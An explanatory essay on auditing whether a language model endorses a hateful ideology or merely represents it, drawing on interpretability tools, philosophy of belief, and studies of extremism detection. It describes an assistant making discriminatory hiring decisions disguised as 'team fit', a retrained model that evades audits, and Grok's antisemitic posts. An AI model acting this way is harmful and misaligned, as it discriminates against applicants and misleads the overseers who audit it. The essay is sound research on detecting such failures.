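# How to tell whether a language model endorses a hateful ideology or only represents it

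## The question and the tools used to look inside a model

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of writing, then trains it further to answer questions as an assistant. The initial body of writing includes some by neo-Nazis and white supremacists, and some about them by historians, journalists and courts. Training on it leaves the model with information about what these movements claim, how they talk and who belongs to them. Interpretability researchers look for this information in the numbers a model computes, so they don't have to rely on its answers alone.

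A model represents a hateful ideology if it carries information about the ideology's claims, vocabulary and adherents in a form it can use. It endorses the ideology, roughly, if it is disposed to let the ideology's claims and values drive what it asserts and decides when it answers as itself. An encyclopedia, for example, represents Nazism in detail without endorsing it.

Suppose an assistant has given users supremacist answers. The developer retrains it, tries the old prompts again and gets unobjectionable replies. Nobody can try every prompt, so the developer wants to learn from the model's internals whether retraining removed the disposition or only stopped it from showing on the prompts tested.

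A chatbot's bad answers alone don't show where the fault lies. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on the social network X. In its first statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI talked about updating the model. Later that week the company blamed a change in code upstream of the bot, "independent of the underlying language model", according to The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that the code had made Grok susceptible to X users' posts, including those with extremist views. If xAI's account is right, retraining the network would have been the wrong repair. The developer in the example has a different problem, because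 the network itself has changed and someone has to find out how.

### Why the ideology has to stay in the model

A model with no information about supremacist ideology would be useless for work that opponents of the ideology want done. It could not, for example, tell a school class what the Nazis taught about race. The obvious test, searching the retrained model for the ideology and passing the model if nothing turns up, would therefore pass a model that can't do this work.

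Coded propaganda takes more detailed knowledge to understand. Members of extremist forums use abbreviations, invented words and ordinary words with a second meaning, partly to keep outsiders from following. For *IYKYK* (2025), De Kock, Talat and colleagues collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynist one, and asked seven models whether given words belonged to a group's private vocabulary. The best model scored 64.4% on the Stormfront words, measured by F1, which combines the share of its hits that were right with the share of real terms it found. Given one post, a model correctly expanded an abbreviated Klan greeting but gave the wrong meaning for the abbreviation at the end. Developers usually remove toxic text before training, and de Kock and colleagues suggest that this could limit a model's grasp of such language. A smaller classifier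 got better at detecting radical content after they gave it extra training on the forum posts.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of small models on the same amount of clean web text and added posts from the anonymous forum 4chan, from none up to 25 percent of the total. Models that had seen more 4chan text were better at detecting toxic statements, but they also wrote more toxically. More 4chan text led to less toxic writing only when the researchers intervened on the models' activations, and then only up to a point. The study covered toxicity in general, so extending its findings to supremacist ideology is an inference.

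To answer a recruiter, a model needs to know the wide range of arguments the recruiter might use. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults who believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. Some of them discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had instructed to debunk it. Their confidence in the theory fell by 16 percent relative to people who chatted with the model about working from home. Of the claims participants gave in support of the "Great Replacement" theory (that Jews are engineering the demographic replacement of white Christians), 60 percent came from one person each, so a stock of prepared rebuttals would have missed many of them. The participants were believers, not recruiters, but recruiters probably use at least as wide a range of arguments.

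The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, also wants models to have this knowledge. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports on more than 25,000 exchanges with six assistants between August and October 2025. Evaluators graded the exchanges on how well the assistants detected and refuted hateful narratives. According to Jewish Journal's *The Algorithm Knows* (2026), a bare refusal did not earn full credit. In JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*, ADL's Daniel Kelley called for developers to train models on the specific characteristics of extremist movements so that the models recognise them.

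Some of ADL's results also show that a model's answers can be hard to interpret. When asked to summarise a document, some models set out arguments for a hateful theory with no counterargument. ADL reasonably counts this as a failure, but the summary doesn't show whether the model endorsed the theory or only did what the user asked.

Retraining probably would not delete the knowledge anyway. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), further training lowered a model's unprompted toxicity, but prompts could still draw toxic text out of it, which led the researchers to ask whether a model can ever fully "forget" such material. Li and colleagues cite later work in which alignment training (which makes a model behave acceptably) bypassed the mechanism behind toxic output without removing it. These findings are again about toxicity, not ideology, but the developer should still expect the retrained model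 to represent supremacist ideology, whether or not the retraining worked.

### Activations, directions, probes, features and steering

A model consists of many layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token of the text it processes. Researchers usually picture a list of ten thousand numbers as a point in a space of ten thousand dimensions. The activations change with every text, but the weights, which are the numbers learned in training, stay fixed while the model runs. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes attitudes that are active at the moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing dispositions, which it would encode in its weights. The developer is asking about a disposition, and activations give evidence about it only through the texts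 on which somebody chooses to run the model.

A *direction* is a line in activation space along which some property of the text varies. One simple way to find a direction is to run the model on texts that have the property and texts that lack it, average the activations of each group, and subtract one average from the other. To place a new text on the line, the researcher multiplies its activations by the direction, number by number, and adds up the products. This assumes that the property lies along a line. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the weak form of this "linear representation hypothesis", that some properties lie approximately along a line, from the strong form, that all or nearly all do. An auditor can work with the weak form, but then has to check that it holds for the property in question.

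A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from the activations. The researcher collects texts with known labels, records the activations *h* for each, and fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for texts with the property and negative for the rest. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on texts that were not used in the fitting. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but showing that the model uses it takes a further experiment.

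A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network, trained without labels, that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few items, called *features*, from a large learned dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) writes the sum as *x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ*, where *x̂* is the rebuilt activation, *b* is a constant, *dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i* and *fᵢ* is how strongly that feature is active. Training penalises the SAE for rebuilding the activations badly and for using too much total feature activity, which pushes most of the *fᵢ* to zero. The paper's largest dictionary had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. After training, a person or another model labels a feature by describing what the texts that activate it most have in common.

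*Steering* changes the activations while the model is writing. The researcher picks a direction *d* and a strength *α*, replaces the activations *h* with *h + αd*, and compares the output with what the model writes without the change. With an SAE, the researcher can instead clamp one feature, which means fixing it at a chosen value. The weights don't change, so the method alters behaviour without retraining, as *From Weights to Activations* (2026) explains.

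*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists three assumptions behind these tools: a simple classifier can read a concept off the activations, adding a direction can push the output towards the concept, and activations are mixtures of such directions. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) reports that even when the first two hold, the direction that detects a concept can be very different from the one that steers it.

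### Five texts and one claim

Five short texts that all involve the same claim illustrate the problem. Paraphrased neutrally, the claim is that white people are by nature superior to everyone else and ought to rule.

| Text | Content | Holder of the claim | Claim in the wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The historian's report | A textbook passage records that a movement's leaders taught the claim | The movement's leaders | Yes |
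| The critic's refutation | An essay states the claim and explains why it is false | The people the critic is answering | Yes |
| The propagandist's speech | A character in a novel asserts the claim to a crowd | The character | Yes |
| The own-voice answer | A user asks the assistant for its view, and the assistant asserts the claim | The assistant | Yes |
| The hiring decision | The assistant ranks two equally qualified applicants for a manager's post, puts the Black applicant second because of the claim, and gives "team fit" as its reason | The assistant | No |

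Only the answer in the model's own voice and the hiring decision would be evidence that the model endorses the ideology. The other texts are the kind that a good reference work would contain or that a good debater or competent novelist would write. Yet the historian's report and the own-voice answer use nearly the same words, and a tool that detects concepts will find nearly the same ones in both. Chalmers similarly points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* may be active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans".

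The table stipulates that the claim shaped the hiring decision, but a real auditor couldn't tell that from one ranking, which might come from chance or from a cruder statistical bias with no ideology behind it. The auditor would have to test many pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race. Even a consistent gap in the rankings would show discrimination but not necessarily supremacism.

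### False alarm and false reassurance

A false alarm is an audit result that treats knowledge of an ideology as endorsement of it. Suppose an auditor runs the retrained model on a hundred supremacist tracts and a hundred cookery articles, subtracts the average activations and calls the result the supremacism direction. The two sets of texts differ in their attitude to supremacism, but also in topic, vocabulary and whether they mention race. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction derived from contrasting texts can pick up whatever else co-occurs in them. If the auditor then gets a high score on the historian's report, they may conclude that the ideology has survived retraining, when the model has only kept the knowledge it needs to teach history. Templeton and colleagues give a similar warning that a feature for lying may reflect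 knowledge about lies rather than actual lying. A developer who acts on the false alarm may keep training until the model can no longer recognise the propaganda it should be catching.

The opposite error is false reassurance, in which an audit clears a model that does endorse the ideology. Suppose the retraining taught the assistant to avoid supremacist statements but did not change its decisions. The auditor applies the same direction while the assistant ranks job applications. Nothing in the applications or the rankings resembles a supremacist tract, so the scores stay low, and the developer releases a model that still makes the same hiring decisions.

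Moving the threshold will not help this auditor, because the direction responds mainly to the claim's subject and wording. The historian, the critic, the propagandist and the own-voice answer all score high, while the hiring decision scores low. Any threshold low enough to flag the hiring decision will also flag the historian. If the auditor raises it until the historian is no longer flagged, it will probably miss the own-voice answer too, since the wording is almost the same.

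## What would count as endorsement

The historian's report and the own-voice answer contain the same claim, so the difference between them must lie elsewhere. Philosophers would look for it in the *propositional attitude*. A proposition is the claim a sentence expresses, which can be true or false. A propositional attitude is a way of relating to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or fearing that it is.

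Chalmers argues that anyone interpreting an AI system has to find its attitudes as well as the propositions it represents. In one of his examples, a system represents the proposition that Australians are unsuccessful. It may believe this, have it as a goal, give it some probability (philosophers say *credence*), or only suppose it to work out what would follow. In another, a system that believes a certain group is often denied loans may simply be well informed, but a system that has this outcome as its goal is a danger to the group.

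The same goes for the claim in the five texts that white people are naturally superior to everyone else and ought to rule. An assistant that believes in this natural superiority will reason from it when the subject comes up. An assistant that gives it a credence of 0.01 is nearly certain it is false. Another assistant could have white rule as a goal without believing in natural superiority, like a person who just wants power for their own group. A fourth, asked by a student what a believer in the claim would think of a new immigration law, has to suppose the claim briefly to answer correctly. All four assistants represent the claim, so finding it in the activations doesn't tell the auditor which one they are auditing.

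Chalmers calls currently active attitudes *occurrent* and standing ones *dispositional*. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Similarly, an assistant disposed to favour white applicants might show no sign of it in its activations while converting a recipe to metric units. But when an assistant summarises a supremacist pamphlet, the pamphlet's claims are active whether or not the assistant is disposed to act on them.

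A single supremacist answer is therefore weak evidence of a stable attitude. Chalmers suggests that a system whose verdict changes with the wording of the question makes different judgments at different times and has no stable belief. He compares this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people. An assistant that affirms a supremacist claim under one wording in fifty might be in this state. Its developer still has a problem to fix, but it would be inaccurate to call the model a white supremacist.

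### Use and mention

An older distinction from the philosophy of language, between using a word and mentioning it, separates some of the five texts. Someone who says that bananas have a peel *uses* the word "bananas", and someone who says that "bananas" has seven letters *mentions* it. Reporting that Dan said "bananas" is also a mention. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to replies to hateful posts online. In one of its examples, a post makes an old antisemitic claim about Jews and money, and a reply mentions the post's words to explain that the claim comes from medieval stereotypes. People who write such replies often leave out quotation marks, and automatic classifiers often mistake the mention for a use.

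The historian and the critic mention the supremacist claim, while the own-voice answer uses it. But use does not always coincide with endorsement. The character in the novel uses words that the novelist may detest. A sympathiser can quote a leader's speech with obvious admiration without saying any of it in their own voice. In the hiring decision, the assistant neither uses nor mentions the claim. Gligorić and colleagues also separate the use-mention distinction from what a speaker is committed to, partly because hateful language is often a question or a hint that asserts nothing.

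### Content, stance and holder

An auditor needs to track the *content* (what is claimed), the *stance* (whether someone asserts, rejects, supposes or acts on the claim), and the *holder* (who takes that stance). One text can involve several holders with different stances. In the critic's essay, the critic rejects the claim that their opponents assert.

Call the supremacist claim C and compare four sentences:

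- The movement's leaders accept C.
- The movement's leaders reject C.
- The assistant accepts C.
- The assistant rejects C.

All four sentences have the same content, C. Even a perfect detector of C would give the same result for each, so an auditor with only that result would have to guess which sentence the model was processing. The result shows that the text contains the claim, but not what stance is taken toward it or who holds that stance.

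A tool has to detect both who is speaking and whether they sincerely assert C. If it detects sincere assertion without identifying the speaker, it will flag the propagandist's speech. If it detects that the assistant is talking about C without registering the assistant's stance, it will flag the assistant's refutations. There is some evidence that models keep these things apart internally. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* that models store what a character believes separately from the choice of whose view to report, though they take no position on whether any of this is belief.

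### Criteria for belief, tried on an ideology

What would an internal state have to be like for an auditor to call it the assistant's belief? Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** what a researcher reads off the state is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
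- **Coherence:** the readings are logically consistent, survive rewording and extend to combinations of sentences.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

They designed these for beliefs about matters of fact. A supremacist ideology includes claims of that kind, such as the "Great Replacement" conspiracy theory, but it also includes values, such as the belief that white people ought to rule, and hostility to particular groups. Chalmers notes that some attitudes, such as worship, are arguably directed at an object rather than a proposition. Hostility to a group seems to be like that. It isn't obvious what proposition a person would have to believe to count as hating Jews.

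Accuracy works for the factual part, but it can mislead. An auditor can check the method on capitals and arithmetic, then use it to assess the model's attitude to the conspiracy theory. Herrmann and Levinstein hope to extend their approach to false beliefs in roughly this way. They also point out that on well-settled facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners or accepted by scientists. If the method has picked up what most people accept instead of what the model believes, it will indicate that the model rejects the conspiracy theory even if the model has come to believe it, because the model still represents most people as rejecting it.

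The accuracy criterion doesn't work for the ideology's values, because there is no uncontroversial answer key for what ought to happen, as there is for capital cities. An auditor could label racist values "false" and egalitarian ones "true", but a reading fitted to those labels could easily track which values most people approve of, which a supremacist model would also represent. The reason for the criterion doesn't apply to values either. Herrmann and Levinstein want accuracy because true beliefs help explain why a model succeeds at its tasks, whereas goals don't contribute to success by being true.

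The coherence test for belief also applies to endorsement, but in a different form. A model that believes something should disbelieve its negation, and its credences should roughly obey the laws of probability. Preferences should instead be transitive, so a model that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. But people who hold an ideology are often incoherent. Antisemitic propaganda, for example, has long described Jews both as inferior and as secretly running the world. A model that had absorbed such an ideology might contradict itself in the same places, so an auditor shouldn't take incoherence on these subjects as a sign that the model has no attitude to them.

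The uniformity criterion also needs adjusting. Herrmann and Levinstein want one reading method that works for cities, numbers and job applicants alike, mostly because this lets researchers measure beliefs in areas where they don't already know the answer. But a method that detects whether a model takes a statement to be true may not detect the model's values, so values would need their own method. Hostility is also selective. A model might treat white applicants fairly relative to one another and discriminate only when a Black applicant is in the pool. An auditor should therefore expect uniform results only across decisions about the targeted group, whether in hiring, lending or housing.

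The use criterion carries over best to endorsement, and the hiring decision depends on it. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a similar case, in which models interview job candidates, rely improperly on race or gender and then justify their recommendations on other grounds. To test for use, a researcher changes the model's internal state and sees whether the output changes in the expected way. But Herrmann and Levinstein warn that what a model does with a belief depends on its goals, since true beliefs help both honest and deceptive models. Showing that a model uses a belief about a group therefore doesn't show whether it uses the belief to help or harm that group. For example, the belief that a group is often denied loans could lead a fair-minded lender to double-check its refusals and a hostile one to refuse more.

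### Coherent preferences that may not drive anything

A model can have coherent preferences without using them, and one experiment suggests that this sometimes happens. *Do LLMs Have Desires* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, describes work that its author did with Yujun Zhou. They gave seven models repeated choices between two outcomes and found coherent preferences in all of them. Some of these preferences were disturbing. The models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more highly than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims much more highly than Christians.

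The researchers then told the models that an outcome would come about if they did well in a writing competition, with tasks that included essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. If the preferences worked like human desires, the models should have written better when an outcome they preferred was at stake. Three judge models scored the writing, and no model reliably did better on any task. The models were capable of better work, because telling them to try harder improved it. They generally did worse when the outcome was clearly harmful, such as research into bioweapons.

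The post concludes from this that such preferences are probably not a safety concern. That seems too quick for an assistant that ranks job applicants, because the experiment measured effort and a biased ranking takes no extra effort. Choosing between two people is also much closer to the original choice task, where the preferences did show up, than to writing a better essay. In contrast to the post, *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum et al., 2026) reports that what models say about their motivation is consistent with their choices, effort and performance. The post's author replies in the comments that a model saying how much it likes a task may just be predicting how well it will do, whereas the post's experiment kept the task the same and varied only the outcome. Neither study tested a supremacist ideology, but together they give an auditor a reason to test decisions about people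 directly instead of inferring them from stated preferences or from effort on other tasks.

Philosophers have a separate list of criteria for desire, which some have applied to language models and which Friedman and Duede (2026) discuss in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Someone who desires a thing typically acts to bring it about, believes it is good, pays attention to information that bears on it and is pleased when it seems to come true. A system doesn't have to meet all of these criteria to count as desiring something, only enough of them. An auditor can test how a model acts and what it pays attention to, and to some extent what it treats as good. There is no agreed test for pleasure in a language model, so a definition of endorsement that depended on pleasure would be useless in an audit.

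### The definition and the reasons for it

A model endorses an ideology if, when answering as itself, it tends to base its assertions and decisions on the ideology's claims and values.

Endorsing an ideology includes more than believing its factual claims or asserting them. An assistant that works to keep Black applicants out of management endorses a racist ideology even if it rejects every one of those claims and never states them. An assertion alone can also wrongly suggest endorsement, since a model trained to please might agree with a supremacist user and then with an anti-racist one.

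The word "drive" is needed because a result can fit an ideology without coming from it. Suppose an assistant gives lower scores to job applicants from certain postcodes, where most residents are Black, because past applicants from there left their jobs sooner. It could do this without relying on any supremacist claim or value. One sign of the ideology would be that the state behind the low scores also influences the assistant's answers on other subjects the ideology connects, such as who should be allowed to vote or immigrate. A person who dislikes an ideology's targets for an unrelated reason would not show that pattern either.

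Endorsement is a disposition, so a one-off output doesn't count as endorsement, and an assistant can endorse an ideology to a greater or lesser degree. An assistant that uses the ideology to settle one close ranking in a thousand endorses it less than one that uses it to settle them all. An assistant can also endorse only part of an ideology, such as its hostility to one group without any of its political programme.

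The definition need not require the model to believe the claims it acts on. Friedman and Duede discuss *acceptance*, the philosopher Michael Bratman's term for treating a claim as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. A defence lawyer, for example, may accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial. Beliefs stay the same from one context to the next and respond to evidence, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can tell the two apart. For an audit of this kind, the context matters more than the responsiveness to evidence. An assistant endorses C if it acts on C by default, whoever is asking, but not if it accepts C because a novelist asked it to write from a fanatic's point of view. Acting on C by default counts as endorsement even if no evidence could change the assistant's answers, since many human supremacists don't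 respond to evidence either.

The definition also doesn't require a mind. Chalmers suggests using "generalized" attitudes, which leave out consciousness and understanding. In this sense, a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. An applicant who loses a job because of an assistant's biased ranking has the same complaint whether or not the assistant felt anything.

### The objection that a model only plays characters

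According to one influential view, a language model has no voice of its own. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes describing chatbot behavior as role play, so that people can use everyday words such as "deception" without attributing to the models human characteristics they lack. On the related "simulator" view, a model trained only to predict text can produce a physician, a villain or a conspiracy theorist as the context requires, and the helpful assistant would be one more character. If so, the assistant's answer would not show that the model endorses C any more than the novelist's propagandist does.

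One reply is that the assistant is an unusual character. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue in *Where is the Mind?* that developers' later training makes it a stable persona, with recognisable values and traits, that the model returns to by default. They describe an experiment in which Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the models' activations. The main direction along which the activations differed between roles had assistant-like roles, such as teacher and librarian, at one end and ghosts and demons at the other. This is evidence that being the assistant is a distinct internal state and not just a label for whatever the model writes.

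The assistant's decisions take effect outside the story. This is a better reply because it doesn't depend on how the persona works inside. An actor who plays a bigoted manager on stage rejects nobody, but if the same actor stays in character in a real personnel office and throws out applications, it hardly matters to the applicants that this is a performance. The definition requires only a consistent pattern in what the assistant asserts and decides, which a character can have. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes further than the audit needs to, and argues that characters in conversations with models may plausibly have minds. It compares them to the characters that people sustain together in a game of Dungeons and Dragons.

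The objection does affect when an auditor should measure a model's values. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the ordinary assistant, the reading is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but the reading for phishing becomes high when the model takes on an evil persona. If values work the same way, a reading taken while the model plays a fanatic reflects the fanatic's values, so the auditor has to take it while the assistant is answering as itself.

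Philosophers disagree about who or what would be doing the endorsing. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that people talk to a virtual entity tied to a particular conversation's thread, not to the abstract model. Beckmann and Butlin think strong candidates include the model as it runs in one conversation and two kinds of persona. If either view is right, "the model endorses C" is shorthand for something like "the assistants this model produces in ordinary conversations usually endorse C".

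The boundary of the assistant's own voice is also unclear. Beckmann and Butlin describe models that gave villainous answers to unrelated questions after training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. Those answers should count as the assistant's own voice, because the user was asking the assistant and hadn't requested a villain. The case is harder when a user spends an hour talking the assistant into playing a fanatical character. The definition attributes the resulting answers to the character, but a developer would still want to know how little persuasion it took.

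### The objection that behaviour is enough

The definition is about what a model asserts and decides, so a critic could say that the developer should study its assertions and decisions, not its activations. Interpretationists have a principled reason to say this, because they hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if treating it as a rational agent that has them predicts its actions well enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, think it rational to have at least some confidence in this view.

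Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, show how far behaviour alone can go. They asked models about 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. For each case they used 16 different prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then tried to explain all the answers in a case with one hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, their formula is

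logit Pr(yes | *z*) = *aⱼ* + *bⱼ* · logit(*z*)

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and *aⱼ* and *bⱼ* are constants for that prompt. The more strongly a model believes, the likelier it is to say yes, at a threshold that differs from prompt to prompt. The researchers estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order between 80 and 95 percent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable, and adding a second hidden number did not detectably help.

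An auditor could try the same with C, by estimating one number from an assistant's answers about race and using it to predict its hiring decisions. If that worked, it would be good evidence of a single attitude behind both. But Smolin and Wilder studied beliefs about yes-or-no facts, so the method may not work for values. Their models also had no evident reason to hide anything. In the running example, the retraining could have made what the assistant says about race unrelated to how it ranks applicants. An auditor using this method would then find that the assistant's answers don't predict its decisions, but wouldn't learn what does.

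The objection is mostly right, because endorsement is a disposition to behave, just as fragility is a disposition to break. But an engineer can tell from a glass's structure that it is fragile, without dropping it. Similarly, the retrained assistant's internals might give the developer some warning of how it will handle applications in formats and languages that no tester tried. They might also show why it ranks applications as it does. Chalmers concedes that a description of a system's algorithm may predict its behaviour better than talk of beliefs and goals, but he thinks only talk of beliefs and goals gives the system's reasons in a form people can follow.

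The comparison with glass also helps the critic, because engineers know which structures make glass fragile only from seeing other glasses break. Friedman and Duede similarly argue that researchers should combine internal tools with demanding tests of behaviour in many different contexts, because internal measurements alone leave too many explanations open. A reading of "supremacism" from the activations is weak evidence of endorsement until someone has shown that it predicts how the assistant behaves in its own voice. A fair test would be whether adding the reading to the assistant's other answers improves predictions of decisions that the auditor set aside for testing.

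No such test could settle one disagreement about what counts as endorsement. Two assistants could, in principle, give the same supremacist answers and rankings in every possible situation, one because it relies on a representation of C and the other because of a vast collection of unrelated quirks. A strict interpretationist would say that both endorse C. Under the definition used here, only the first does, because C doesn't drive the second assistant's behavior. Neither should be used to rank job applicants, but they would need different repairs.

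## Evidence from training text and hate-speech classifiers

To look for endorsement inside a model, an auditor first needs example texts labeled as hateful or harmless. Annotators or other language models usually label these texts, and both sometimes give a report about extremists the same label as the extremists' own words.

### Extremist documents in a training corpus

Dolma is an open collection of about 3 trillion tokens of English text, compiled to train the OLMo models. Most of it comes from standard web collections, so other developers' models have probably been trained on much of the same text. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) randomly sampled 200,000 documents from Dolma and asked four language models whether each one was extremist.

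Three of the four prompts each used a different definition of extremism. The UK government defines it as promoting an ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's rights or liberal democracy, or to help others do so. The researcher J.M. Berger defines it as the belief that one's own group can never succeed or survive without hostile action against another group. Alex Schmid lists many traits, such as being antidemocratic, fanatical and willing to use political violence. The fourth prompt covered any document that met at least one of these definitions. GPT-4o mini then rechecked every document that a model had flagged. The table gives the number flagged, with the number GPT-4o mini confirmed in brackets.

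| Model | UK government | Berger | Schmid | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 587 (225) | 1,356 (286) | 1,058 (241) | 1,262 (280) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 519 (221) | 373 (189) | 680 (233) | 986 (274) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 315 (195) | 367 (208) | 329 (193) | 526 (241) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 (150) | 301 (176) | 205 (157) | 390 (217) |

Llama flagged more documents under Berger's definition alone than under all three definitions together, which is inconsistent, and Nikolaev and Mattheis call the model unreliable. For a single definition, the number of documents flagged varies sevenfold, from 195 to 1,356, but the number confirmed varies less than twofold. The smaller variation is only partly reassuring because the same model did all the confirming.

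Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, then read 30 documents that both Gemma and GPT-4o mini had judged extremist, ten for each definition. Mattheis judged only 10 of them extremist. Nine of those were right-wing, including two that openly called for violence, and one was left-wing. Six others were hate speech without any extremist narrative, four were news articles about extremists or terrorist events, and one was a text arguing against extremism. The remaining nine included violent or partisan writing that wasn't extremist and local political discussions that Mattheis couldn't classify without more context.

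So the models had flagged texts like the historian's report and the critic's refutation, which is the mistake that worries the auditor. The UK definition's careful wording didn't prevent this. It requires an author to promote the ideology, yet the ten documents chosen under it included a news article and the text arguing against extremism.

The form of the documents also made it hard to tell who held a view. Some were discussion threads in which posts by several people ran together, so an extremist's claim and somebody else's reply could look like the work of one author. Nikolaev and Mattheis also told the models to ignore a document's source and author, which human readers rely on.

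Sixteen of the 30 documents, or about half, were extremist or hate speech. Applied to all the confirmed documents, that share gives about 100 in the sample of 200,000, or 1 in 2,000. At that rate, Dolma's roughly 5 billion non-code documents would include about 2.5 million. Nikolaev and Mattheis allow for a tenfold overcount and estimate hundreds of thousands. They call this a lower bound because nobody checked whether the first model had missed extremist text in the documents it rejected. But the share of half rests on one expert's reading of 30 documents, and a sample that small is compatible with a true share anywhere from about a third to about 70 percent.

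Even so, the estimate indicates only what text a model trained on Dolma is likely to have learned from, not whether the model endorses the views in that text, opposes them, or does neither.

### Classifiers that mistake counterspeech for hate

Gligorić and colleagues measured the same confusion with pairs of texts, each pairing a post that contained hate speech or misinformation with a reply that disputed it. Experts wrote the replies to the hateful posts. Across 1,826 pairs, the reply shared a run of 3.4 words with the post on average, so a classifier that relies on wording will receive similar input from both. The researchers asked models whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. In a separate test, they asked whether the text was itself hate speech or misinformation.

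GPT-4 mistook 20 percent of the replies to hateful posts for uses of hateful language, and it classified 8.9 percent of the replies as hate speech. Older tools did worse. The toxicity score from Perspective, a widely used moderation service, flagged 20 percent of the replies, and a classifier trained on the ToxiGen dataset flagged 24 percent. The ToxiGen classifier also missed 78 percent of the hateful posts, so a tendency to flag too much doesn't fully explain its errors.

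Across hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the replies it had mistaken for uses, but only 4.5 percent of those it had recognised as mentions. It also flagged 12.2 percent of replies defending Jews, but under 1 percent of those defending migrants. Surprisingly, quotation marks seemed to make wrongful flags more likely. Among replies to hate speech, GPT-4 flagged 29 percent of those with quotation marks and 7 percent of those without, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

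The researchers then explained the distinction to GPT-4, told it that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, gave it examples and asked it to reason step by step. GPT-4's error rate on replies to hate speech fell from 8.9 to 1.6 percent, and the share of hateful posts it caught fell from 80 to 78 percent. The instruction alone or the examples alone lowered the error rate to about 5 percent.

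A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so GPT-4 must already have had most of what it needed to tell the replies from the posts, even though it often failed to when the prompt didn't explain the difference. In an audit, a misclassification is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an internal representation of the distinction.

### Detecting antisemitism since GPT-4

GPT-4 is an old model now, and later studies of antisemitism detection have had mixed results. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets, 17 percent of which annotators had labelled antisemitic using the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached an F1 score of only 0.66.

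Patel and colleagues examined 260 tweets that all eight models had labelled differently from the annotators. A quarter were quotations or news reports, and this group included most of the tweets labelled antisemitic that the models missed. The counterspeech study would have suggested the opposite error, with models flagging harmless reports. One news-style tweet said that a broadcaster had fired a Palestinian journalist for supporting her people and exposing Israel's crimes. The annotators labelled it antisemitic, but none of the models did. The annotators could see links, images and replies, so they may have had context that the models lacked. The label may also be wrong, in which case the study counted eight correct answers as errors. Patel and colleagues thought that some of the "antisemitic" tweets the models had missed needed more context to justify the label.

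The models' false alarms mostly involved offensive language and stereotypes. Some were cruder errors, such as flagging a baseball player's name because it resembled a slur.

A five-step prompt improved the models' results, apparently because it directed them to consider the author. When the researchers removed one step at a time, results got worse without the step on whether the author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it, and without the step on whether the author's stance towards Jews was favourable. Removing the step that compared the tweet with the official definition seemed to help most models.

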